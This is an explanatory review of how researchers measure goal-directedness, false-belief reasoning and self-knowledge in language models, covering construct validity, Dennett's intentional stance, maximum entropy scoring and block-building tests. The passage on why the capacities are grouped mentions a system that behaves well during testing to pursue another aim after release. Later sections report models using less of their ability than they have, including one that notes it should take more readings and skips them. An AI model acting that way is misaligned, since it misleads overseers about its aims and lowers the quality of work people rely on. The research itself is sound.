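# Measuring agency, false-belief reasoning and self-knowledge in language models: the proxy metrics and their validity

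## What the three measures are meant to measure

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. Developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Many also connect it to tools and let it work through multi-step tasks, and they usually then call the system an agent. Researchers in machine learning, psychology and philosophy want to know whether these systems have three capacities that people have. Agency is the capacity to act in pursuit of goals. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge and intentions to oneself and others, and to use them to predict or guide action. A self-model is whatever information a system holds about its own behaviour, knowledge or internal states. Researchers can't observe any of these directly, so they score behaviour instead.

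To measure agency, researchers may give an agent blocks to stack and record whether it rebuilds the tower after the blocks fall. For theory of mind, they tell a model that Sally put her marble in a basket and went out, and that someone moved it to a box while she was away. They then ask where Sally will look for it. The correct answer is the basket, since she believes the marble is still there. For self-knowledge, they ask a model how often it would give in if users disputed its answers, then compare the forecast with how often it does. Each procedure produces a proxy metric, a number that stands in for something unobservable. These numbers are fairly easy to get, but each needs its own argument for what it is evidence of.

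### Why researchers group the three capacities

In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Ward (2025) argues that an AI system must have agency, theory of mind and self-awareness to count as a person. This extends to machines a tradition, from John Locke to Harry Frankfurt, of using such capacities to define a person. Having all three may not be enough, because a body or an identity that lasts through time may also matter.

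Ward states the agency condition in two ways and treats them as essentially equivalent. The first is that it is useful to describe the system in terms of beliefs and goals. The second is that the system adapts its behaviour robustly, across a range of general environments, to achieve coherent goals. A chess program adapts well only within chess, while a language model copes with many settings but may change its behaviour in response to an irrelevant feature of the prompt.

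The theory-of-mind condition requires mental states about mental states, such as a belief about what somebody else believes, and the ability to use them in communication. In Ward's account, self-awareness has four parts. A system should know facts about itself, such as when its training data end. It should also know that these facts apply to it. A system could know that assistants of a certain type send users regular updates, but send none because it doesn't recognise that it is one of them. It should be able to introspect, which means learning about itself from internal information rather than from its training data or the prompt. Finally, it should be able to reflect on its own aims and change them. The self-prediction score is mainly relevant to introspection. Ward knew of no evaluation for reflection on one's own aims, so even a system that predicted its own behaviour perfectly would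 have met only part of the self-awareness condition.

Ward reviewed the evidence available at the beginning of 2025 and found it "surprisingly inconclusive". Models sometimes outscored people on theory-of-mind tasks, but their performance varied widely with the wording of the prompt. On factual questions about themselves, they did better than chance but significantly worse than the human baseline. Those results describe models from 2024 and earlier, while the definitions are less dated. The definitions also depend on one another, which matters for measurement. The theory-of-mind condition relies on the agency condition to settle whether a system has any mental states. Anyone who doubts that a model has beliefs must therefore also doubt that it has beliefs about Sally's beliefs, however well it predicts where she will look for her marble.

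Safety research gives another reason to group the three conditions. A system that behaved well during testing in order to pursue a different aim after release would need to have that aim, have some idea of what its overseers believe, and know that it was being tested. Ward ties each condition to this possibility.

### What it takes to have a belief or a goal

All three scores can lead people to say that a model wants or believes something, and philosophers disagree about what would make such statements true. Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) describes three ways a person playing chess against a computer could predict its next move. In the design stance, the player assumes the machine works as designed and predicts the move from its program. In the physical stance, the player uses the machine's physical state and the laws of nature, as people tend to do when something has broken. In the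 intentional stance, the player assumes the machine has certain information and goals, and works out the most rational move given both. Dennett thought the intentional stance was the best hope of beating the strongest programs of the day, which had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance.

Dennett thought it was misplaced to doubt whether the computer really has beliefs. To call something an intentional system is to claim only that we can explain and predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, and the predictions are the same whether we speak of beliefs or of an "information-store". The choice of stance is pragmatic and does not depend on what the system is made of or whether it is conscious.

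Dennett pointed out that ascriptions of belief and desire depend on each other, which makes his approach less permissive for a tester than it sounds. We predict that a mouse will avoid the hole where a cat is waiting because we assume that the mouse has seen the cat and wants to live. When such a prediction about a person fails, we first revise what we took the person to know or want. Similarly, an agent that leaves its tower in pieces may have dropped the goal, or it may never have registered the collapse. A researcher who wants to score an agent's goals therefore has to establish separately what the agent had information about.

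Other theories require more, and *AI Wellbeing* (2025) orders them by how much internal structure a believer must have. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker's view is near the undemanding end. He holds that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Representationalism is at the demanding end, since it requires that a system have an internal state representing whatever it believes. Almost all the theories that *AI Wellbeing* considers allow for language agents to have beliefs and desires.

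Representationalism requires researchers to examine a model's internals. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) illustrates this with an experiment by Li and colleagues, who trained a model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The model learned to produce mostly legal moves. Li and colleagues then trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a model's internal activations, to tell whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. This shows that the activations carry information about the board, but not that the model uses it, because a powerful enough probe could recover the list of moves and compute the board from that. To test whether the model does use it, researchers edit the activations that represent one square and check whether the model's next moves change to suit the altered board.

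From evidence of this type, Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models do have robust internal representations of the world. They leave open whether the models also have dispositions to act that are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of their output. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) similarly holds that describing a model as having beliefs would probably not be very useful if it had no internal states of the right sort. This makes representation relevant to whether the description is useful, whereas Dennett did not appeal to representation. David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, uses the terms "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", which leave open whether these are real beliefs and desires.

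The choice of theory changes what a false-belief test has to establish. Under the intentional stance, a model passes if treating it as having a view of what Sally believes reliably predicts its answers across many altered versions of the story, including versions where a simple shortcut would lead to a different answer. A representationalist also wants to find a state inside the model that represents Sally's belief, distinct from whatever represents the marble's real position, and to show that altering that state changes the answer.

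### Constructs, reliability and validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance", and distinguished the attribute from the performance. Suppose a questionnaire correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. The correlation needs no interpretation if the questionnaire is used only to predict sweating. But if a psychologist offers it as a measure of proneness to anxiety, other explanations are possible, such as that it measures academic ambition. The psychologist then needs other evidence, for example that scores also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness and with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with career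 aims. A construct gets its meaning from its place in a web of such relations, which Cronbach and Meehl called a nomological network.

People who accept different networks can draw opposite conclusions from the same data. Cronbach and Meehl imagined one psychologist who uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another who also counts repressed hostility. Evidence that persuades one that a test measures aggressiveness may persuade the other that it does not. A follower of Dennett and a representationalist could disagree in much the same way about whether a test measures agency in a language model.

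Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct it is meant to measure. There are several kinds of evidence, and all of them require the score to be reliable. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Term | What a researcher checks | Example from the three scores |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Repeating the measurement gives the same result | An agent rebuilds its tower about as often in a second batch of runs as in the first |
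| Content validity | The test items cover the whole of the construct | A theory-of-mind test includes mistaken beliefs about people's motives as well as about moved objects |
| Convergent validity | The score agrees with other measures of the same construct | Agents that persist with the tower also persist with an unrelated task |
| Discriminant validity | The score is distinguishable from measures of different constructs | False-belief scores do more than track scores in reading comprehension |
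| Criterion validity | The score matches or predicts an outcome that people accept as the standard | The forecast rate of giving in matches the observed rate |

Criterion validity is easiest to establish for self-prediction, because researchers can check a model's predictions against its later behaviour. But this check validates the score only as a measure of forecasting accuracy. A self-model is a construct and, like agency and theory of mind, has no agreed criterion. Cronbach and Meehl described the same kind of problem in research on "empathy", which many studies had measured by how well a judge predicted the questionnaire answers of a person the judge had briefly observed. A mathematical analysis then showed that the scores depended on attributes of the judge that affected how they perceived anyone, so the scores were not evidence of insight into the particular person. Similarly, a model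 might predict its own behaviour well by using information about how language models generally behave.

Lin (2027) explains in *From Prompts to Constructs* that random error in a measure weakens its correlations with everything else, and that its correlation with a criterion cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. If the reliability is 0.40, the highest possible correlation is √0.40, or about 0.63, even if the criterion contains no error. Established questionnaires for people usually have reliabilities of 0.70 to 0.90, and many measurements on language models fall well below that. High reliability does not guarantee accuracy, however. A clinical thermometer in boiling water gives the same reading every time, but that reading is the top of its scale, far below the water's temperature.

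In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and comparing all the correlations, so that the effect of a trait could be told apart from the effect of the method. Two measures of one trait by different methods should agree more closely than measures of different traits do. Their classic example of a test that failed this comparison was a test of social intelligence that Robert Thorndike had examined in 1936. Its subtest on recognising other people's mental states correlated more strongly with a plain vocabulary test (0.47) than with two other social-intelligence subtests (0.23 and 0.31). Theory-of-mind scores for systems trained entirely on words could likewise reflect verbal skill more than the ability they are meant to measure.

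Work on language models often lacks this kind of evidence. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) from leading conferences and found that 53.4% of the articles gave evidence of construct validity. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

### From a score to a mind

Drawing a conclusion about a mind from a test score takes three separate inferences, and a study can support one but not the next. One is from the score to stable behaviour. Lin describes a study in which models seemed to have human-like preferences in moral dilemmas, but many of these preferences reversed when other researchers relabelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". Across a range of tasks, trivial formatting changes have shifted accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring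 the Machine*, goes further and argues that a model has no fixed answer for a test to find, because the prompt helps produce the answer. She wants evaluators to report distributions of responses instead of single verdicts. The inference also depends on whose behaviour is being measured. Chalmers holds that a user talks to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. If he is right, a model that predicts its behaviour in other conversations is, strictly, predicting the behaviour of other entities.

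Even when a model behaves consistently, researchers still have to trace that behaviour to a specific capacity. Strachan and colleagues, whose 2024 experiments Lin discusses, gave several models a battery of theory-of-mind tests. LLaMA2-70B did poorly on most of them but beat both GPT-4 and the human participants on the difficult test of recognising a faux pas. It did so because it had a fixed tendency to answer that the character had not known something, which happened to be correct on that test. When the researchers added stories that implied the character did know, the model failed to adjust its answers. Its behaviour was consistent, but it would have been wrong to attribute it to theory of mind. Lin uses the term "measurement phantom" for a regularity like this that is mistaken for a psychological phenomenon.

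The last inference is from having the capacity to having a mind or moral status, and the score itself does little to support it. Goldstein and Levinstein note that, on one influential view, whether something can be harmed depends on whether its desires are satisfied. Evidence of desires would then be morally important, though they allow that consciousness may also be required. Some people also treat theory-of-mind scores as a proxy for consciousness. That reading assumes that only a conscious system could keep track of what others believe, which correct answers on false-belief tests cannot establish. Dennett would not grant this assumption, since he ascribed beliefs to chess computers without regard to whether they were conscious. Lin discusses a similar problem with emotion tests. Elyoseph and colleagues found in 2023 that ChatGPT reached expert-level scores on a scale of emotional awareness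 made for people. Lin takes this result to show that the program could produce fitting language about emotions, but not whether it had any of the experience that emotional awareness presupposes.

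## Goal-directedness as predictability from a goal

Dennett's intentional stance suggests a way to measure agency. If it is useful to ascribe a goal to a system, then knowing the goal should make the system's actions easier to predict, and researchers can calculate how much easier. The result depends on the baseline. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares the goal-based prediction with a mechanical description of the same behaviour, while *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) compares it with chance.

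### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues say that an observer treats a system as a device by describing it with a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and as an agent by describing it with a goal. For a thermostat, the rule "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. For AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, the goal "win at Go" is much shorter than a mechanical description of the network that picks its moves, which would be a very long list of numbers.

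Orseau and colleagues gave each type of description a prior probability of one half and used Bayes' rule to update it on the observed behaviour. They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid that contained four coloured balloons. The device descriptions predicted each move from the triangle's last move and the contents of the cell in front of it. The agent descriptions assumed that the triangle was heading for one of the balloons but sometimes made mistakes. When the triangle ran in circles, the odds overwhelmingly favoured the device description. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured the agent description by more than 900 to 1. The triangle still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough.

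In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The agent description fit this path much better than the device description if it allowed the goal to change, but worse if it assumed a single fixed goal. A test that assumes a fixed goal can therefore mistake a system that changes goals for one that has none.

### From a candidate goal to a score

MacDermott and colleagues adapted their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, from inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for working out which goal best explains observed behaviour. They wanted to measure how far behaviour looks like the pursuit of a goal at all.

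The calculation starts with a candidate utility function, which gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the system supposedly prefers. It also uses the system's policy, which is the probability of each action in each situation.

The next step is to predict how a system with that utility function would behave. The system might be good or bad at achieving high utility, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every average utility that some policy could attain. For each average, they select the policy with the highest entropy, meaning the most random of the policies that attain it. This adds no assumption about the system beyond its level of success. The selected policies form the maximum entropy policy set.

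Finally, they find the policy in the set that best predicts what the system actually does, and subtract the score that pure guessing would get:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{m\in\Pi_U}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log m(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

- U is the candidate utility function and π is the system's actual policy.
- Π with the subscript U is the maximum entropy policy set for U, and m is one policy in it.
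- D is a decision, and the sum runs over all the decisions the system makes.
- Pa with the subscript D is whatever the decision directly depends on, such as what the system observes.
- |dom(D)| is the number of available actions, so 1/|dom(D)| is the probability of guessing the action by chance.
- 𝔼 with the subscript π is the average over what happens when the system follows its actual policy.

### A mouse and a piece of cheese

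In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse stands in the middle of a grid, with cheese to its left or right with equal probability. The mouse can see where the cheese is, and moves either towards it or away from it. The candidate utility function gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

With a single decision like this one, every policy in the set gives the mouse the following probability of moving towards the cheese:

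$$m(\text{towards})=\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+e^{-\beta}}$$

When the rationality parameter β is zero, the mouse moves at random. As β increases, the mouse becomes more likely to move towards the cheese, until it almost always does. When β is negative, the mouse tends to move away.

Suppose the mouse really moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction also says 80%, which requires β to be ln 2. The average log-probability of its moves is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. A guess gives ln ½, or about −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. The same sum for other mice gives these results:

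| What the mouse does | Average utility | Best-fitting β | Average log-probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always moves towards the cheese | 1 | +∞ | 0 | 0.69 |
| Moves towards it 80% of the time | 0.6 | 0.69 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| Moves at random | 0 | 0 | −0.69 | 0 |
| Moves away from it 80% of the time | −0.6 | −0.69 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| Always moves away from it | −1 | −∞ | 0 | 0.69 |

A score of 0.69 means that a prediction based on the goal gives each move twice the probability that chance does. The maximum score rises with the number of decisions, reaching 6.93 for ten decisions of this kind, so raw scores from tasks of different sizes are not comparable.

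A mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the same score as one that always finds it. The policy set covers every attainable level of success, including levels far below chance, so it contains a policy that predicts the avoidance perfectly. Equal scores are reasonable for testing whether the mouse's results could be an accident, because the mouse has to respond to the cheese's position to miss it every time. But a high score therefore does not show that a system is pursuing the candidate goal. MacDermott and colleagues note that researchers could make the score negative for any policy that does worse than random.

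The score does not depend on the units of utility, because researchers let β vary. If they fixed β at 1, doubling all the utilities would make the mouse that always gets the cheese look more goal-directed. The score is zero for any outcome the system cannot influence.

This test is easier to pass than Orseau and colleagues' because it compares the goal with chance, while theirs compares it with rival explanations. A mouse with a simple reflex to turn towards the smell of cheese would score 0.69, the same as a mouse that had planned its route. Under Orseau and colleagues' method, the reflex might be the better explanation because it is such a simple rule.

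### When nobody knows the goal

Researchers often have no particular utility function in mind. They might suspect that a content recommender is trying to influence users' preferences but not know in which direction. In such cases, MacDermott and colleagues take a class of utility functions, such as every function of users' preferences, and report the highest score that any function in the class achieves. For the mouse, the only cases to consider are that it prefers cheese, prefers no cheese, or is indifferent.

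For larger problems, which require a search, MacDermott and colleagues represented the utility function as a small neural network and adjusted it, together with β, to best predict the behaviour. They tested this in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares in which an agent must reach a goal in one corner without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. They widened the goal from one square to four and scored the best policy for each size. The score for the environment's own reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, since reaching a larger goal is weaker evidence of aiming for it. With the utility function unknown, the score stayed between 32 and 36, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal therefore predicted its behaviour better than the real reward did.

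The search can also miss the best explanation. With a single goal square, it reached 34.3, although the environment's own reward scored 37.8, so a low score may only mean that the search failed.

Mistakes lowered the scores a great deal. A policy that acted at random a tenth of the time scored 2.4 for the environment's reward and 26.1 with the utility function unknown. This is probably because maximum entropy policies make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas a random action is as likely to be disastrous as harmless. If so, the score reflects both how consistently an agent pursues the goal and what kind of mistakes it makes.

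### Whether a goal belongs to the system or the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from behaviour or from a system's internals. In their view, a score measures how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples are less damaging than others. If there is no cheese in the grid, every strategy is equally good, so wandering about is indistinguishable from searching perfectly. Maximum entropy goal-directedness is zero in this case, which seems right. They also regard problems of this kind as technical and easy to fix.

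A more serious problem is how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that particular piece, any piece, or an end to its hunger. If the grid contains one piece of cheese, all three goals predict the same moves. Researchers can swap the cheese for another food, but some finer distinctions will always remain untested. One of MacDermott and colleagues' own theorems supports this objection. If an action can affect a later outcome only through an intermediate one, the system must score at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the later one. So the scores cannot show which of the two it ultimately wants.

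Other agents complicate the calculation further. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice competing for the cheese. If the first mouse moves away from the cheese, the second has to judge whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. To do that, it needs a model of the first mouse's reasoning, which may include a model of the second mouse's reasoning. The methods Rajcic and Søgaard consider for such cases quickly require too much computation.

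Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside the system would solve these problems. Two systems could pursue the same goal through entirely different internal processes. A mouse might find cheese by looking for something yellow, in which case nothing inside it would represent cheese. To test the idea, they trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks on one of two classification tasks, then trained probes to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, but the probes did no better than chance.

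This experiment is weak evidence about language model agents. The networks only sorted data points and took no actions, so their tasks are goals only in a loose sense. The probes also read raw weights, whereas researchers who decode plans from language models usually read activations. The argument about how finely to describe a goal is harder to rebut, and it does not depend on the experiment.

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, replies to the worry that ascribing a goal is only an interpretation. He points out that the measure makes the interpretation explicit, since every score is relative to a stated utility function or class of utility functions. Anyone can therefore see what the researchers assumed and try a different candidate. Researchers who agree on the candidate, variables and environment should also get the same score, so the choice of candidate does not make the result arbitrary.

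But Clark concedes that the measure shows only that a system behaves as if it were maximising some utility function, not that this function is the system's own. This is enough for his argument about the incentives of any system with a certain kind of goal, but not for finding out what a particular system is trying to do. The concession also brings him close to Rajcic and Søgaard, who accept that such measures can be useful if researchers are open about their assumptions. The remaining dispute is over whether such a score should be called a measure of goal-directedness. A follower of Dennett could say yes, while a representationalist would also want evidence from inside the system.

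### Predicting what a system will do elsewhere

A goal is most useful if it lets us predict what a system will do in a new situation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that past behaviour may not be enough for this, even if we know what the system is trying to achieve.

They imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B, to help as many patients as possible recover. It always picks the treatment it expects to work better, and its expectations are correct for the patients it was trained on. Of those patients, 40% have good blood pressure. All of that group recover on treatment B, and half recover on A.

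Now suppose a hospital gives every patient another drug that guarantees good blood pressure. The earlier data do not show how the other 60% of patients would respond. Overall recovery on treatment B could be anywhere from 40%, if none of those patients recovered, to 100%, if all did. On treatment A it could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal world models that both match the earlier data exactly. In one, 80% of patients recover on B and 20% on A. In the other, 40% recover on B and 80% on A. The observer cannot tell which model the AI has, so cannot tell which treatment it will choose.

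The observer can rule out a choice if the new condition was common enough in the earlier data, because the ranges then stop overlapping. Observing the system in several environments also helps. But an observer who knows only that something about the patients has changed, and nothing about how, cannot rule out any choice. All of these results assume that the observer knows the AI's real utility function. If the AI has learned to pursue some proxy, and the observer knows nothing about how the proxy relates to recovery, the observer can infer nothing from the AI's past behaviour about its choice in the new situation.

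A maximum entropy score is similarly limited because it describes behaviour only in the situations the researchers sampled. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves lead them to different parts of the environment. A high score in one environment is therefore not evidence of the robust adaptation that Ward requires of an agent.

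### Applying the measure to language models

No published study appears to calculate maximum entropy goal-directedness for a language model. The closest is *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), which fits a policy of the same mathematical form to a model's actions to infer how much the model values each state of its environment. It estimates those values from the model's internal activations, so it indicates which states the model seems to prefer but does not calculate MacDermott and colleagues' score.

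One obstacle is choosing which outcomes the candidate goals can be about. A language model acts by writing text, and if the goals can be about the text itself, the score becomes trivial. For any model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt, some utility function ranks exactly those answers highest, so the model gets the maximum score whatever it writes. Researchers therefore have to look at effects outside the text, such as which files an agent changes. If they leave out the outcome the agent is pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low. They also have to include the instruction in the description of the goal, because an agent that does as it is told will pursue different outcomes when its instructions differ.

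To do the calculation, researchers also need to be able to run other policies in the same environment, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that it may be intractable when there are very many possible situations. Identifying the agent's actual goal from its behaviour is even more demanding. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), it is possible in principle if the observer can see everything relevant and design new environments at will, and if the agent is a perfect maximiser whose goal carries over to every environment. Agents built on language models are unlikely to meet these conditions.

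Even if the calculation succeeded, ability would confound the score. An agent trying hard at a task beyond its abilities may behave almost at random and score close to zero. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore measures what a model can do before judging whether it uses that ability.

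## Goal-directedness as full use of ability: the block-building tests

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, by Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, defines goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". On this definition, a weak model that does its best is more goal-directed than a strong model that uses only some of its ability, even if the strong model gets better results. Everitt and colleagues test the parts of a task separately to estimate how well each model would do if it used its full ability.

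### The formula

The score places a model's results on a scale that runs from random behaviour to the best the model could manage:

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\bar{R}_{\text{actual}}-\bar{R}_{\text{random}}}{\bar{R}_{\text{full}}-\bar{R}_{\text{random}}}$$

- R is the return, which is the total reward on the task, such as the height of a tower. The bar means that it is an average over many runs.
- The labels "actual" and "random" mark the returns of the model itself and of a policy that chooses actions at random.
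- The label "full" marks the highest average return that any policy with the model's level of ability achieves.

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of four blocks, whose heights vary evenly between 5 and 10 cm. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the best two make one of 17 cm. Suppose also that this model's measurements are imperfect, so that it would average 16.6 cm if it did its best. These invented results show how the score works:

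| Actual average height | Calculation | Score | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.9 cm | 1.9 / 1.6 | 1.19 | The researchers underestimated the model's ability |
| 16.6 cm | 1.6 / 1.6 | 1 | The model uses its ability fully |
| 16.2 cm | 1.2 / 1.6 | 0.75 | The model leaves some of its ability unused |
| 15.0 cm | 0 / 1.6 | 0 | The model does no better than chance |
| 14.6 cm | −0.4 / 1.6 | −0.25 | The model does worse than chance |

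A model can score 1 without building the best tower. The score is also sensitive to small errors in the estimate of ability. If the researchers had estimated this model's best at 16.2 cm rather than 16.6 cm, an actual average of 16.2 cm would have scored 1 instead of 0.75.

### Inferring ability from subtasks

Everitt and colleagues ran their tests in a simulated world of blocks that the model controls through text commands, such as measuring a block or stacking it on another. The model can reason in writing before each command, and the program then returns the result.

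In the Information Gathering task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks without knowing their heights. Each measurement contains random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The model is told that readings may be noisy, that repeating them helps, and that there is no limit on how many it can take. With one reading each of an 8 cm block and a 9 cm block, the shorter one will look taller about 20% of the time. Averaging five readings of each block reduces this to about 3%.

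To find out how well a model can measure, Everitt and colleagues gave it a separate Height Estimation task, in which it only had to report the height of one block. They recorded its errors and used them to simulate the full task:

1. Take the true block heights from one of the model's actual runs.
2. Add to each height an error drawn at random from the model's Height Estimation results.
3. Choose the two blocks that now appear tallest, and record their true combined height. This is the return from full use of ability.
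4. Choose two blocks at random and record their combined height. This is the random return.

For example, suppose the true heights are 9.5, 8.6, 8.2 and 6.0 cm, and the errors are −0.2, −0.3, +0.4 and +0.1 cm. The measured heights are then 9.3, 8.3, 8.6 and 6.1 cm, so the simulation picks the first and third blocks. Their true combined height is 17.7 cm, while the best pair would reach 18.1 cm. Averaging 10,000 such simulations gives an estimate of how tall the towers would be if the model measured as carefully in the full task as in the subtask.

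### The other tasks and the persistence checks

In the Cognitive Effort task, the model must divide all the blocks into two towers so that the shorter one is as tall as possible. It is given the heights and only has to state its answer, but five blocks allow 15 divisions. The subtasks measure how many divisions the model can list, how accurately it calculates the height of the shorter tower, and how well it picks the best division from a list.

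Plan and Execute also requires the model to build the towers. A fifth of the time the program replaces the model's command with a random one, and a fifth of the time it inserts an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. An extra subtask tests whether the model can build towers to a given plan. The Combined task is the same, except that the model must also measure the blocks.

Everitt and colleagues compared these scores with two simpler measures of persistence. In the falling-tower task, the model has 15 blocks to stack, but the tower collapses at a preset height, and the model can give up or start again. The second measure is the number of readings a model takes in the Height Estimation task. This resembles tests in which people can stop at any time while the reward for continuing shrinks, because the tenth reading improves an estimate much less than the second one does.

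### Results on eight models from 2025

In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested two Claude models (3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet), three GPT models (3.5 Turbo, 4 Turbo and 4o) and three Gemini models (1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash). They ran each model on every task and subtask with 30 random seeds, using three, four and five blocks. Most models were not fully goal-directed on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and the results did not rule out that they were fully goal-directed. The tests therefore leave little room to measure improvement in later models.

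Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run of the Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and went ahead without them, building towers that were not the best possible.

But taking fewer readings can also be sensible. In one run of the Information Gathering task, the same model measured four blocks once each, then took three more readings of the two that seemed tallest, and built the best tower. Measuring the two short blocks more precisely would have wasted time. Everitt and colleagues reply that most models did not arrange the blocks optimally, so taking fewer readings was not justified. The score also avoids this problem because it depends on the height of the tower, not the number of readings.

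The scores measured how well a model did compared with what its subtask results predicted, rather than its success at the task. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building to a given plan, but their scores were lower because they did no better than the other models when they also had to make the plan. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also made mistakes on Plan and Execute, but they scored very highly because they did about as well as predicted.

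The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which Everitt and colleagues take as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. This agreement is only limited evidence of convergent validity. All four tasks use the same environment, and three of them share the subtasks on dividing blocks between towers, so an error in measuring one ability would affect several scores in the same way. Everitt and colleagues accept that establishing goal-directedness as a construct would ideally take hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains.

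The persistence checks support the scores less well. Models that rebuilt the fallen tower more often tended to score higher, except for the Gemini models, which made up three of the eight. The median number of readings matched the scores for every model except Gemini 1.5 Flash, but the pattern was much weaker for the mean. Everitt and colleagues preferred the median because weaker models sometimes repeated the same command in a loop.

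### When persistence is not pursuit of the goal

A model stuck in a loop can look persistent. Psychologists distinguish goal-directed actions from habits by checking whether the actions change when their outcomes do. Researchers could do the same here by varying the noise in the measurements. If a model is measuring deliberately, it should take more readings when they are less accurate and stop after one when they are exact.

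Even deliberate repetition can work against the goal. *Explore or Confirm?* (2026) tested newer models on finding the best of many candidates from noisy measurements. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 re-tested candidates they had already measured and tried too few new ones, even though untested candidates remained. Using the number of repeated measurements as a measure of goal-directedness would make these models look more goal-directed than GPT-6.1 Sol, which did not re-test too much.

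Keeping to a choice can be an equally misleading sign of goal-directedness. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), a model had 50 rounds to delegate work to either of two other agents, one of which was better. Models usually settled on one agent within the first few rounds and kept to it, doing little to find out whether that choice served the goal. In many runs, they had settled on the worse agent.

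Giving up is also ambiguous because it depends on what the model expects to happen next. When the tower falls, the model receives a message attributing the collapse to strong winds that are making construction very difficult. In one run, an early version of GPT-4 Turbo concluded that building a tower might not be feasible and stopped. Gemini 1.5 Pro started again and finished all 15 blocks. GPT-4 Turbo may have been less committed to the goal, or it may have expected the wind to knock down the next tower too. Researchers could separate these explanations by telling the model that the wind has stopped.

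### What counts as a model's best

The formula requires a measure of ability, but researchers can see only what a model does in the subtasks. A model that takes one reading of each block, both when measuring is its only task and when it is part of a larger one, will match the simulation and score about 1, even if it could have taken many more readings. Everitt and colleagues therefore have to assume that subtasks require less motivation than whole tasks.

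They defend this by arguing that performance would not drop if models held back equally in the subtasks and the larger tasks. The drop is good evidence that models hold back more in the larger tasks, but it does not show that they do their best in the subtasks. In sample runs of Height Estimation, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped after five readings and Gemini 1.5 Flash after three, although neither had a limit. If such runs are typical, the subtasks underestimate ability and the scores are too high. The error could also go the other way, since a larger task may give a model more opportunities to notice its mistakes.

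*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) raises the problem that tests of what a model tends to do often also measure what it can do, if some situations are harder than others. A study of self-reported motivation illustrates this. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five older models to rate their motivation before each task. On average, the ratings correlated at 0.33 with another model's judgement of the models' performance. But the ratings were low for tasks such as counting to a billion, which no model could finish in a single reply, and they correlated at 0.80 with a factor that combined the models' ratings of mastery and fear. The models may therefore have reported less motivation for tasks they were likely to fail, in which case the link between motivation and performance would partly reflect ability.

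### Effort and planning

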